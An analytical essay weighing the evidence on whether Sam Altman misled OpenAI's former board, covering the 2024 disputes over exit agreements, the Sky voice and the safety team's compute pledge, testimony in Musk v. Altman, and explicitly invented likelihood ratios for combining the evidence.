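OpenAI's specialist safety work also shrank. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) cites a former researcher who said that nearly half of the staff who had once focused on the long-term risks of powerful AI had left by late August. According to Tech Brew, when the New Yorker later asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or a comparable disaster, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing". The representative may not have recognised the term. Altman told the magazine that OpenAI would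 still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", a much weaker commitment than a fifth of its compute for one defined problem.

### Altman's part in the restatement

Altman's post began "as we said last july", but OpenAI had said something different then. Someone who read only the post would have thought that at least a fifth of the company's computing resources was going to safety, and that this had been the plan all along. He also left out that the fifth was to be calculated from the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. Kwon had at least indicated that limit by referring to resources OpenAI had already secured.

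Altman's post was misleading, but it has not been proven to be a lie. He made the statement himself, so judging it does not depend on what McGrew or Murati did. He had argued for creating the team, and the pledge had been in the news for more than two months, so he very likely knew what it was for. But he was summarising a company position in a short, informal post, and he may have been thinking only of the accurate point that other teams could share the compute.

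The New Yorker reported a similar incident from earlier that year. After newspapers described Altman's plan for a chip venture that might raise trillions of dollars, he told an internal meeting that OpenAI's safety teams had been "looped in". Leike sent him a message urging him not to falsely suggest that the effort had approval. Altman's words may have been true if he meant only that somebody had told the safety teams about the plan, but Leike evidently thought they would give listeners the wrong idea. Because Leike objected at the time and in writing, his message is better evidence than a recollection years later.

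Senators who formally question a company are entitled to accurate answers, and so are employees who choose their jobs partly because of its promises. Misleading either group is more like misleading a board than being evasive with the press is. Even so, OpenAI's restatement of its promise is only weak evidence for the charge, because many companies with honest chief executives quietly redefine an awkward target and then announce that they are meeting it.

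### What the prior board knew about the compute

OpenAI made the pledge four months before the board dismissed Altman. If Altman had assured the directors that the team was getting its compute while knowing that it was not, that would be direct evidence for their charge. None of the main accounts of the pledge mentions such an assurance. The examples that thezvi quotes from the New Yorker's description of Sutskever's memos and Amodei's notes include conflicting job offers and evasions about safety requirements, but not a shortage of compute.

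Altman would also have found it hard to hide a shortage from this board, because Sutskever sat on it while leading the team. Sutskever would have known about refused requests at least as soon as Altman did, and could have told the outside directors. They might still have had a fair complaint if Altman had dismissed their questions, but no director has publicly described asking him about the team's compute.

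The timing further limits the episode's relevance to the directors' charge. If five of Kahn's six sources are right, the shortage was worst after November 2023, by which time Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had left the board. Altman's misleading post came nine months after the board dismissed him. Both are therefore relevant mainly as evidence of his character. Only the dissenting source describes a serious shortage while Altman answered to the prior board, and that account doesn't include anything he told the board.

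## What did sworn testimony in 2025 and 2026 show about the charge itself?

Unlike the disputes of May 2024, testimony in Musk v. Altman revealed some of what Altman had told his directors. In that lawsuit, Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business, and asked the court to remove them from OpenAI's leadership. Musk had a commercial interest in the outcome because he had launched a competing AI company, xAI, in 2023.

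Altman's honesty was central to Musk's case, so lawyers questioned most of the people involved in the dismissal under oath in pretrial depositions in 2025. Heath (2026), in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence in January 2026. The three-week trial began in Oakland, California, in late April. Two weeks in, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no "smoking-gun document" had emerged. The evidence about the dismissal was likewise mostly people's recollections.

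### The incidents behind the dismissal

McCauley gave the clearest list of the board's reasons. Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* quotes her deposition, in which a lawyer asked her about six incidents and she confirmed that each had contributed to the board's decision. The lawyer supplied most of the wording and McCauley mostly answered "yes", so her testimony is better evidence of the board's reasons than of Altman's exact words. The "safety panel" below is the internal group that reviewed OpenAI's models before release.

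| What Altman allegedly did | Who had first-hand knowledge | Did it mislead the board? |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to tell the board before releasing ChatGPT | Toner and other directors | Yes, by omission, if he saw that they needed to know |
| Failed to disclose a GPT-4 test in India without the panel's review | McCauley, about what he left out | Yes, by omission, if he knew |
| Claimed McCauley had said that Toner should obviously leave the board | McCauley, about her own words | Yes, if he said it to another director |
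| Said the panel had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 | Not clear from McCauley's answer | Yes, if he said it to directors and it was false |
| Said the legal department had told him that GPT-4 Turbo did not need the panel's review | Murati, who heard him say it | Not directly, since he said it to Murati |
| Dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board | Toner | No, this was resistance to oversight |

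The launch of ChatGPT is the best established of these. Toner repeated under oath that she had learned of it from Twitter, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a courtroom live blog by Robertson, Lopatto and Field. Altman certainly knew that his company was releasing a product, whereas his knowledge of the exit papers has to be proved. But he may not have realised that the directors would want to hear about a launch his staff considered minor.

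Toner also said the omission had not surprised her, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things". This suggests that Altman routinely left the directors uninformed, which supports the word "consistently" in the board's charge. But it also makes it a little less likely that he deliberately concealed this launch, because a chief executive who seldom tells his directors anything may not have thought about them.

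Shivon Zilis, a director when ChatGPT came out, testified that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern about the lack of notice. She is a weaker witness than Toner because Musk's lawyers represented her, her answers in court often differed slightly from her deposition, and Musk's counsel had described her relationship with Musk as "at times" romantic. Still, her account is some evidence that directors other than those who later voted against Altman shared the complaint.

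Altman's alleged remark about McCauley is potentially more damaging because it would be a false statement, not just an omission. McCauley is the best witness to what she said. Sutskever's deposition makes it plausible that the subject came up. He recalled discussing Toner's possible removal with Altman after Toner published an article criticising OpenAI in October 2023, and said he had supported removing her at one point. If Altman invented McCauley's opinion to win over another director, he did what the board accused him of. But he could also have exaggerated or misunderstood a lukewarm remark, and no recording or message from their conversation has become public.

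The claim about the three GPT-4 enhancements could be just as serious. But the lawyer who asked about it did not specify whom Altman had told or how many of the three the panel had approved, and McCauley answered only that it "was a factor".

### Toner's further examples

Toner described another omission, which may matter more than the one about the launch of ChatGPT. After people at a dinner asked D'Angelo about OpenAI's startup fund, which invested in young companies, he emailed the board to find out how it worked. From the replies, the directors learned that Altman owned the fund. They had regarded him as an independent director, meaning one with no financial interest in OpenAI.

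Toner knew firsthand what Altman had not told the board, but she was less certain about who owned the fund, calling him its owner "as I understand it". If he owned it only on paper and had no claim to the profits, he had less to disclose. Even so, directors responsible for policing conflicts of interest would have wanted to know that the fund was his.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, raised a similar omission at the trial when he challenged Altman for telling a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, without mentioning an indirect interest (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported that Altman confirmed in court that he had such an interest through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run. Altman did not make the Senate statement to the board, but the indirect interest also bears on whether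 he was an independent director.

In Toner's account of an attempt to remove D'Angelo, Altman may have broken a promise to her, a fellow director. In April 2023 Altman emailed the board that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large, because his company offered a product built on other companies' language models. Toner thought this contradicted a rule the directors had already agreed on, under which only companies training their own advanced models were a problem. Brockman then gave a different reason, that D'Angelo's two roles as customer and director were causing communication problems inside OpenAI. At Toner's urging, Altman said he would first talk to D'Angelo about these problems. She later found out that he had either never spoken to D'Angelo or never tried to solve the problem, and had complained only that the product used models from Anthropic, a competitor.

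Toner knew firsthand what Altman had promised her, but she learned from someone else what he said to D'Angelo. She inferred that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove an active director, and that inference is reasonable if she remembered the sequence of events correctly.

One of Toner's complaints shows Altman being open with the board. He suggested personally contributing several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Will Hurd, a politician he expected to return as a director. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected, and he dropped the idea. Toner thought the proposal showed total disregard for the board's independence. That may be fair, but Altman told the directors about it before acting.

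### Sutskever's memo and its sources

Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal, but a pattern involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that she traced the decision to Sutskever, who had come to her with his concerns. The outside directors, most likely through D'Angelo, then asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots.

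According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial record of his testimony on 1 October 2025, Sutskever used disappearing email to send the three outside directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He kept the memo from Altman because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

The memo shows that the directors had specific allegations before they acted. It is much weaker evidence that the allegations were true, because Sutskever had heard many of them from other people. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He based his claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour on what Murati told him about a conversation with Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it.

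Sutskever also did little to check the memo's claim about GPT-4 Turbo, which was that Altman had lied to Murati about the opinion of Jason Kwon, OpenAI's senior lawyer at the time. He never spoke to Kwon, and he admitted in the deposition that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety panel or whether Altman had opposed that review. He also never spoke to Diane Yoon, who had attended some of the meetings between Murati and Altman that he described. Asked why he hadn't approached the people he named, he said it "didn't occur" to him. The memo suggested that the directors talk to several of them, but he didn't know whether anyone had.

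Sutskever said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters, but when the lawyer asked whether he had learned facts that changed his view, he said no. He still thought second-hand information could be a useful reason to investigate further. He also called the process before the dismissal rushed, which matches the WilmerHale review, and blamed the board's inexperience.

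Sutskever did have direct experience of one episode in the memo. He testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever was a director as well as chief scientist, so Altman was speaking to a board member, though presumably he was addressing him as an executive. Telling two rivals what each wants to hear can be dishonest, but it can also result from indecision. Sutskever could also have learned what Altman told Pachocki only from Pachocki or someone else.

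Sutskever's interests could have biased his testimony in either direction. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) describes him as collecting evidence throughout that year, whereas in the deposition he said he had considered removal for a year and mentioned a request for screenshots. On either account, he may have selected material that supported a decision he had already made. But he still owned OpenAI equity when he testified and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees, so he also had reasons not to damage it.

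He said he changed sides in November 2023 and supported Altman's return because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed. That explanation is consistent with the memo being accurate.

### What Murati heard from Altman

Murati had witnessed first-hand some of what Sutskever reported. In her video deposition, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety panel. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth.

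She had direct knowledge of Altman's statement to her but did not know what the lawyers had told him. She testified that she checked with Kwon afterwards, so her belief that the statement was false seems to depend largely on his answer. Kwon could confirm whether he had given any such advice, but the main reports of the trial have not included his account. Altman may have lied, or he may have mistaken a lawyer's informal remark for permission, and either could have weakened a safety check.

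Altman gave the false clearance to Murati, so it did not directly mislead the board. McCauley said the directors had seen screenshots about it, which means they learned of the problem from the material Murati supplied. They could reasonably have concluded that if Altman misstated legal advice to his chief technology officer, he might do the same to them. That is an inference about his character, but the false clearance supports it much more directly than the dispute about an actress's voice does.

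David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, told the jury that a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and falsely saying that none was required. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, notes that Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour and that he was assuming facts Molo hoped to prove. His opinion is therefore relevant only to how serious such conduct would be.

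Murati's answer to a broader question was close to the board's phrase. When a lawyer asked whether, by the autumn of 2023, she thought Altman was candid, truthful and honest with her, she said "not always". She paused for a long time before answering, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper that carried Reuters' report. She also said that he had undermined her and set executives against one another. Her testimony is first-hand evidence of how he treated a close colleague while the prior board was in office.

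But Murati also testified that she had wanted Altman back and that the directors had not followed a process anyone could trust. She said her criticism was entirely about management, and in a private memo to him in September 2022 she had complained of panic, chaos and too many projects. Field, in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, thought her exhibits mostly confused her own story. Her support for his return makes it harder to dismiss her as an enemy, but it also shows that she did not think being "not always" honest settled whether he should keep his job.

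At the trial, Molo cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who had said that Altman misled or lied to others. Their agreement would be very strong evidence if each had reached that conclusion independently. If, for illustration, each independent witness doubled the odds that the charge was true, eight would multiply the odds by 256. If seven were only repeating the eighth, the odds would only double. The real case is in between. Toner and McCauley described their own dealings with Altman, but Murati's information reached the directors through Sutskever's memo, and Toner and McCauley's testimony about GPT-4 Turbo does not independently confirm Murati's.

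### Altman's answer and the evidence in his favour

Altman denied the charge under oath. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, and he spoke of "misunderstandings", according to Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco in *‘Are you completely trustworthy?’*. He would not concede that the board had fired him for lying, and blamed the rupture on miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

Altman's denial is about intention, so it is a better answer to the alleged lies than to the complaint that he kept the directors uninformed. It is plausible in some cases, because he was asked about many conversations from years earlier, and innocent misunderstandings accumulate in a company growing that fast. But the denial is weak evidence, since he would probably have given it whether or not the charge was true.

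Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, gave more specific support, testifying that Altman had been honest with him "in all of my direct experiences". This is first-hand evidence that Altman does not lie to everyone, but the board had not alleged that he did. It is much weaker evidence against the directors' complaint, because a chief executive who withholds facts from his board may have no reason to deceive Achiam.

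Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, testified that Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest and had sent a note listing them before the board updated its policy. This testimony is relevant because the charge concerned Altman's candour with directors, but Taylor joined the board only after Altman's reinstatement. By then Altman had already been fired over his candour and had strong reason to be careful. The note does not contradict Toner's account of the startup fund, which concerned an earlier period.

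Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described the board as "amateur city". Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he could not get clear answers from directors about the specifics of their decision and thought there might have been some "jealousies". He knew first-hand what the directors had told him but did not claim to know what Altman had told them. Microsoft was also a defendant in the case.

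The directors may have said little to Nadella because they had no good reasons, because they feared a lawsuit, or because they wanted to protect the colleagues who had given them information. The memo shows that they had reasons to give, but it does not excuse their failure to explain themselves to OpenAI's largest investor.

OpenAI's lawyers looked for another motive in the directors' dealings with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that within days of dismissing Altman, the board discussed merging the two companies, and that Toner was, as he recalled, the most supportive. The talks could suggest that some directors wanted to weaken OpenAI or hand it to a competitor they trusted more. But Sutskever placed them after the dismissal, and although he had voted to remove Altman, he was very unhappy about the idea of a merger.

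OpenAI's lead lawyer told reporters that Musk's team had resorted to a "character assassination" of Altman instead of proving its claims. That objection has some force against Musk's lawsuit, because Altman could have misled his deputies without breaking a promise to Musk as a donor. But it is a poor answer to the board's charge, which was about Altman's candour.

### What the judge let the jury hear

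In an order on evidence dated 25 March 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed witnesses to say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the dismissal. She barred OpenAI's witnesses from telling the jury that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation on which the company relied, because such testimony would have required a "mini-trial" on the investigation itself. For the same reason, she saw no basis for admitting the board's resolutions or the press release about WilmerHale's findings. She did not decide whether the investigation had been sound.

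The order also excluded a former OpenAI executive's social media posts of 17 May 2024 about why he left. The date and description match Jan Leike's posts about safety and "shiny products". The judge treated the posts as hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they say is true. Musk argued that he was instead offering them to show that he had not sued too late, because he had no reason to discover OpenAI's commercial turn sooner. The judge rejected this because Musk had already said that he concluded in 2023 that OpenAI had turned commercial, and hired lawyers that year.

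She allowed questions about the article that Toner and McCauley had published in the Economist in May 2024, since both women were witnesses and could testify about what they had written. She excluded a Wall Street Journal article about the dismissal, along with testimony that merely quoted or responded to it, because none of the trial witnesses had written the article. A party could still ask to use excluded evidence to challenge a witness's credibility, or ask her to reconsider if the other side raised the subject.

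The order also let OpenAI bring up xAI, so the jury could weigh Musk's motives as well as Altman's. The judge called Musk's involvement in that company highly relevant because his credibility and possible financial incentives were at issue.

The three May 2024 disputes, over the exit agreements, Sky and the 20% compute pledge, seem to have played little part in the trial, including in Musk's attack on Altman's honesty. The accounts of the testimony by Ortutay and O'Brien, Gold and colleagues, and Bloomberg mention none of them, though a passing question may have come up during the three weeks of evidence.

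Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, told the jury about the closure of the Superalignment team and of her own team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence. Under cross-examination, she agreed that commercial AI products needed a great deal of computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her answer touched on how OpenAI used its resources but did not address whether the company had kept its compute pledge.

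### A verdict about the filing deadline

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors deliberated for about two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Decoder (2026) reports that the jury answered only the verdict form's questions about the deadline and did not decide the allegations themselves.

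The verdict therefore did not decide whether Altman had deceived Musk, let alone the board. Molo had told the jurors in his closing argument that OpenAI could not win unless they believed Altman. OpenAI won, but that does not mean the jurors believed him, because they could have decided the question of timing from what Musk knew and when he knew it.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. No ruling from that court appears to be public yet. A successful appeal over the deadline would not establish that Altman was dishonest either, though it might lead to another trial where that question came up again.

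### Direct testimony against the three episodes

The testimony about the startup fund and the ChatGPT launch is stronger evidence for the charge than anything in the three episodes, because it concerns facts Altman himself knew and the directors he had to report to. In the exit agreements dispute, it is unclear whether he knew of the threats. In the other two disputes, the people he may have misled were mostly outsiders or employees.

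Evidence about what Altman told the board counts for more here than equally strong evidence that he tends to mislead people. In the earlier invented example, an episode with a likelihood ratio of 3 for that tendency raised the probability that he had misled the board from 60% to only 70%. Testimony with the same ratio, but directly about what he told the directors, would raise it to about 82%.

This advantage is smaller for the alleged lies than for the omissions. Toner and McCauley knew what Altman had failed to tell them, and they could have been left uninformed even if, as he says, he was not trying to deceive anyone. The evidence for the alleged lies depends more on exact words, memories of old conversations, and witnesses who had fallen out with him. The 2024 disputes sometimes have better records on those points. Altman signed the holding company's papers, and his post about the compute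 pledge can be compared word for word with the original promise.

D'Angelo could strengthen or weaken the directors' account more than most other witnesses. He uncovered Altman's ownership of the startup fund, probably asked Sutskever for the screenshots, and voted to dismiss Altman, but he stayed on the board that took Altman back. Toner said Altman had promised to have a conversation with D'Angelo, and D'Angelo knows whether it took place.

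## Do the three episodes together support the board's case?

With no sworn testimony available, many people who decided in 2024 that the old board had been right about Altman relied on the three disputes of that May, which they saw as a pattern. Each dispute is weak evidence that Altman misled the directors. Weak evidence can add up, as when several unreliable witnesses who have never met tell the same story, but these disputes add up to less because they partly share the same causes and because reporters were already looking for such stories.

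### Who saw a pattern

The former directors did not use the three disputes to support their case. In an Economist article of 26 May 2024, Toner and McCauley stood by the dismissal and cited statements from senior leaders, according to Business Insider. *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Kachwala, 2024) reports that they saw two later developments, Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff, as bad signs. The departures were related to the missing compute, but the later events Toner and McCauley cited did not include the exit agreements, Sky or the compute pledge. Their main conclusion, which could be true even if Altman were perfectly honest, was that governments must regulate AI companies because self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

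Toner was blunter on the TED AI Show podcast two days later. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board and misrepresented what was happening at the company, "in some cases outright lying". She said he always had an innocent-sounding explanation, but eventually the four directors who dismissed him could no longer believe what he told them. Hetzner reproduces a post in which she says she had recorded the interview a few weeks earlier. That was probably before any of the three disputes became public, so she is unlikely to have shaped her accusations to fit them. For the same reason, it means little that her best-known examples did not include the exit agreements.

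Journalists made the connection instead. Hetzner wrote that Toner's remarks might pass for sour grapes on their own, but they followed similarly damaging accusations from Leike and Johansson. Meyer (2024), in *Sam Altman’s reputation gets dragged further into the mud*, listed the voice dispute, the safety departures and the unmet compute pledge, and called Toner's claims "yet another reason to view Altman as fundamentally untrustworthy". This reasoning is partly sound, because neither Leike nor Johansson had voted to dismiss Altman, so they had no such decision to justify. But Hetzner made the pattern look clearer than it was by overstating what both had said. He wrote that Johansson suspected Altman of blending her voice into Sky, when she had only asked how OpenAI made it. He also wrote that Leike had accused managers of never intending to provide the promised resources, when Leike had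 complained in his posts of sometimes struggling for compute.

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz has argued for a pattern at greater length, but he draws mostly on other events. In *OpenAI #12*, he defends the dismissal by citing what Altman allegedly told directors and executives. One example is Altman's alleged claim that a safety panel had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, when Toner found that it had approved only one. Mowshowitz treats the exit agreements mainly as a way for OpenAI to control people and the public story. He concludes that either the board had a duty to dismiss Altman or its members are "outright lying", which leaves out the possibility that honest directors misunderstood him. In April 2026, he accepted that none of the alleged lies was a smoking gun on its own, but argued that together they made the result clear.

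The largest collection of such material is *The OpenAI Files* (2025), which two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, compiled to oppose OpenAI's restructuring plans. It names "CEO Integrity" as one of four areas of concern, but lists the exit agreements under secrecy instead. The Tech Oversight Project's press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), cites more than 200 sources and quotes the group's director as saying that Altman "has repeatedly lied to board members".

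That number overstates the independent support. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, pointed out that news outlets had already published much of the information. The front page quotes Vox on the exit agreements and Leike on "shiny products", but they are not new evidence to anyone who had read both in May 2024. It also quotes Murati and Sutskever doubting that Altman should lead OpenAI to artificial general intelligence, but their opinions about his fitness for the job are not evidence of what he told the board. The two groups say they took no money from OpenAI's competitors, which removes one reason to distrust them. But they set out to collect concerns, so their collection will contain few examples of Altman being open.

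### How the new board and Altman replied

Taylor and Summers replied to Toner and McCauley in the Economist on 30 May. They wrote that WilmerHale's review had rejected the idea that concerns about AI safety made it necessary to replace Altman, and that in six months of nearly daily contact with the company they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". They explained that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. That may excuse Altman for not telling the directors about the launch, but it does not contradict Toner's claim that he hadn't told them.

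In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called the article a "highbrow attack" on Toner. He argued that the old directors had shown good faith by giving up control rather than letting the company fall apart. His complaint of misdirection is fair on one point, because the findings Taylor and Summers quoted did not cover what Altman had told the board.

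The new directors' own experience of Altman is more relevant, because he reported to them. It is still limited evidence, since it began after he had lost his job over his candour. Their six months included the weeks in which OpenAI noticed the clause in its exit papers and the months in which managers refused the Superalignment team's requests for compute. If Altman told the directors about these problems before reporters did, that would count in his favour. If they first read about the exit papers in Vox, much as the old board had learned of ChatGPT from Twitter, their description of him as "highly forthcoming" would be hard to defend. Neither man appears to have said publicly whether Altman told them first.

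In May 2024 Altman responded to the disputes one at a time, as separate mistakes and misunderstandings. The Verge's interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* (April 2026) suggests that he has since accepted part of the general complaint. Farrow, who spoke to him many times for the New Yorker, says Altman now attributes the behaviour to a wish to please people and avoid conflict. Altman acknowledges that it caused him problems, particularly earlier in his career, and says he has at least partly moved past it. This is not an admission of lying, and weeks later he denied under oath that he had tried to deceive the board.

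Altman's explanation fits some allegations better than others. Someone who hates to disappoint people might well give two rival researchers the same assurance, or promise a worried safety team more compute than the company could spare. But hating to disappoint people does not explain why OpenAI would threaten departing staff with the loss of their savings, or how it chose a voice actress. So even if Altman is right about himself, his explanation connects only one of the three disputes, the one over compute, to the behaviour the directors described.

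### The pattern argument, premise by premise

Few of the people who see a pattern have set out the argument in full. It needs four premises:

1. Each dispute involved a misleading statement.
2. Altman was responsible for that statement.
3. The disputes resemble what the board had alleged.
4. An honest chief executive would be unlikely to have three such disputes by coincidence.

If all four are true, Altman probably tends to mislead people, which makes it more likely that he misled the board.

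Sky is the exception to the claim that every dispute involved a misleading statement by Altman, since nobody has shown that any part of his reply to Johansson was false. Those who see a pattern can point to OpenAI's misleading first explanation, but there is no evidence that Altman wrote or approved it. It would be more honest to argue from the other two disputes alone, but the pattern would then be much less striking.

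As chief executive, Altman was responsible for whatever OpenAI did, but he can be accountable for letters that Kwon and Yoon signed, or for requests that McGrew turned down, without having deceived anyone. Employees plausibly learn from their chief executive what they can get away with, so a company that often misleads people probably has a leader who tolerates it. But such a pattern is better evidence of the standards he enforced than of his own honesty.

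A better reply is to count only what Altman wrote himself. This leaves his 18 May denial about the exit agreements and his inaccurate 1 August restatement of the compute pledge. The restatement is the clearer case, because anyone can compare it with the original promise. But he published it about two months after Hetzner and Meyer wrote about a pattern, so it can't have helped persuade them.

The directors complained that Altman kept things from them and gave them false assurances, whereas the 2024 disputes concerned employees, an actress and the public. Toner's remark about innocent-sounding explanations seems to connect the two, since Altman offered one each time: he had not known about the threats, the likeness was a confusion, and the compute was always meant for the whole company. But an honest person who is wrongly accused also gives an innocent-sounding explanation, so the resemblance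 supports the board's case only where Altman's explanation turns out to be false.

The compute pledge comes closest to this. Toner also said that Altman had several times given the board "inaccurate information about the formal safety processes", as Meyer quotes her. Telling directors that a panel had approved more than it had is similar to telling the public that OpenAI had promised something broader than it did, because both make the company's safety work sound better than it was. This specific similarity supports the board's case more than the general point that both cases involve honesty. The similarity would be closer if Altman had also misdescribed the team's compute to the directors, but none of them has said that he did.

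### Combining the three disputes

The usual way to judge whether three disputes are too many to be a coincidence is to give each dispute a likelihood ratio and multiply the ratios together. The ratios below are invented to represent the views of someone who finds the pattern convincing and those of a sceptic.

| | Convinced | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Exit agreements | 3 | 1.2 |
| Sky | 1 | 0.9 |
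| Compute pledge | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| All three multiplied | 4.5 | About 1.19 |
| Probability of the charge, starting from 50% | 82% | 54% |
| Probability of the charge, starting from 20% | 53% | 23% |

The sceptic's 0.9 for Sky means the dispute counts slightly in Altman's favour. One could argue in its defence that a habitual deceiver would have been more likely to make a claim that the dated casting records contradicted.

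Most of the disagreement is about the exit agreements. Changing only the sceptic's ratio for them, from 1.2 to 3, would raise the combined ratio to 2.97 and the probability from 54% to 75%. The case from all three disputes therefore depends mostly on whether Altman knew of the threats connected with those agreements. The pattern will persuade readers who are sure he lied about the threats, but not those who think he signed the papers without reading them.

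The convinced reader's 82% may also be the probability that Altman tends to mislead people, rather than the probability that he misled the prior board. A ratio of 3 for the exit agreements is easier to defend for the tendency than for the specific charge. If the probability of the tendency rises from 50% to 82%, the probability that he misled the board rises only from 60% to 73%, on the same invented assumptions as in the earlier example.

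### Shared causes

We can multiply the ratios only if the disputes are independent, meaning that if we already knew whether the charge was true, learning of one dispute would not make another more likely. Otherwise, each new ratio has to account for what we learned from the earlier disputes. If we learn nothing new from a second dispute, its ratio is 1, however serious the dispute is.

Suppose that all three disputes were symptoms of disorganised management and are relevant to the charge only for that reason. Suppose too that a chief executive who misled his board has an 80% chance of running a disorganised company, while one who did not has a 40% chance. Learning for certain that OpenAI was disorganised would then double the odds that the charge is true, raising its probability from 50% to 67%. More symptoms could make us surer that the company was disorganised, but no number of them could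 raise the probability of the charge above 67%. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 for each symptom would wrongly exceed that limit at the second symptom, giving 69%.

The three disputes probably share some causes. OpenAI was competing hard, growing quickly and releasing products under pressure, which plausibly contributed to both the shortage of compute for researchers and the carelessness over Sky. The exit agreements are the most independent of the three, because the clause dated from 2019 and somebody had to draft it deliberately.

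All three disputes became public between 17 and 21 May, though the conduct behind them was spread over about five years. Two events close together are enough to explain the timing, so it adds nothing to the case against Altman. OpenAI's demonstration of GPT-4o on 13 May set off the argument about Sky. The departures of Sutskever and Leike in the following days drew attention to the Superalignment team and to what OpenAI made people sign when they left.

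The Fortune article that revealed the missing compute also retold Johansson's accusations, so its readers were likely to see the disputes as one scandal.

### When reporters are already looking

Reporters had been looking for examples of dishonesty since the dismissal, and Farrow told The Verge that competitors had compiled dossiers on Altman. Farrow also said he spent months checking rumours about Altman's private life and found nothing to corroborate them.

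Embarrassing stories are weaker evidence of deception when reporters have searched for them, even if every story is accurate. Suppose reporters examine 30 aspects of a company's conduct, and each has a 10% chance of producing an embarrassing story under an honest chief executive and a 15% chance under a deceptive one. Each story then seems 1.5 times as likely under the deceptive executive. Multiplying the ratios for three stories gives about 3.4, which would raise the probability of deception from 50% to 77%.

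But reporters who look in 30 places will usually find at least three stories. The chance is 59% under the honest chief executive and 85% under the deceptive one. If we know only that they found at least three, the ratio is about 1.4, and the probability that he is deceptive is 59%, not 77%. If we also knew that the other 27 inquiries had found nothing, the ratio would fall to about 0.7 and the stories would count slightly in the chief executive's favour, because we would expect three stories under the honest one and four or five under the deceptive one.

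Nobody knows how many leads reporters followed at OpenAI in 2024 or how many came to nothing, because newspapers seldom report that they found no problem. The example also treats all embarrassing stories alike. A document proving that Altman had lied would be strong evidence no matter how long someone had searched for it, because searching does not make an honest person more likely to have lied. Selection therefore weakens the vague pattern argument, which counts scandals, much more than it weakens an argument from particular false statements.

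### Careless management as a rival explanation

The main alternative to a habit of deception is that OpenAI grew faster than its managers could handle. Some support for this comes from Gretchen Krueger, a former employee who publicly criticised the company in May 2024. She said people's concerns "should not be misread as narrow, speculative, or disconnected", but the improvements she called for, as Gizmodo quotes them, were in decision-making, accountability, transparency, documentation and policy enforcement. Most of these are remedies for bad management, though a company whose leader misled people would need some of them too.

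Deception should mostly produce errors in OpenAI's favour, while carelessness should also produce some that hurt it. By that test, OpenAI does not look merely careless. Altman's reference to "previous" exit documents, the first explanation for withdrawing Sky and the restatement of the compute pledge all made the company look better than the facts did. The main exception is his one-word post, "her", which gave Johansson's lawyers something to use. The test is imperfect, however, because outsiders rarely complain about mistakes that benefit them, and press officers everywhere choose flattering wording.

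Another test is how OpenAI responded once somebody noticed each problem, since a company that had merely been careless should have been willing to put things right. OpenAI withdrew Sky within four days of opening talks with Johansson's team. It was slower with the exit agreements. It kept issuing them for some time after its staff had noticed the clause, and released most former employees only once Vox had the documents. With the compute pledge, it widened the promise instead of supplying what the team had asked for. Carelessness explains how each problem began better than it explains how OpenAI responded to the last two. But a company may delay a correction or redefine a promise because putting things right would be expensive or embarrassing, even if its chief executive has not lied to anyone.

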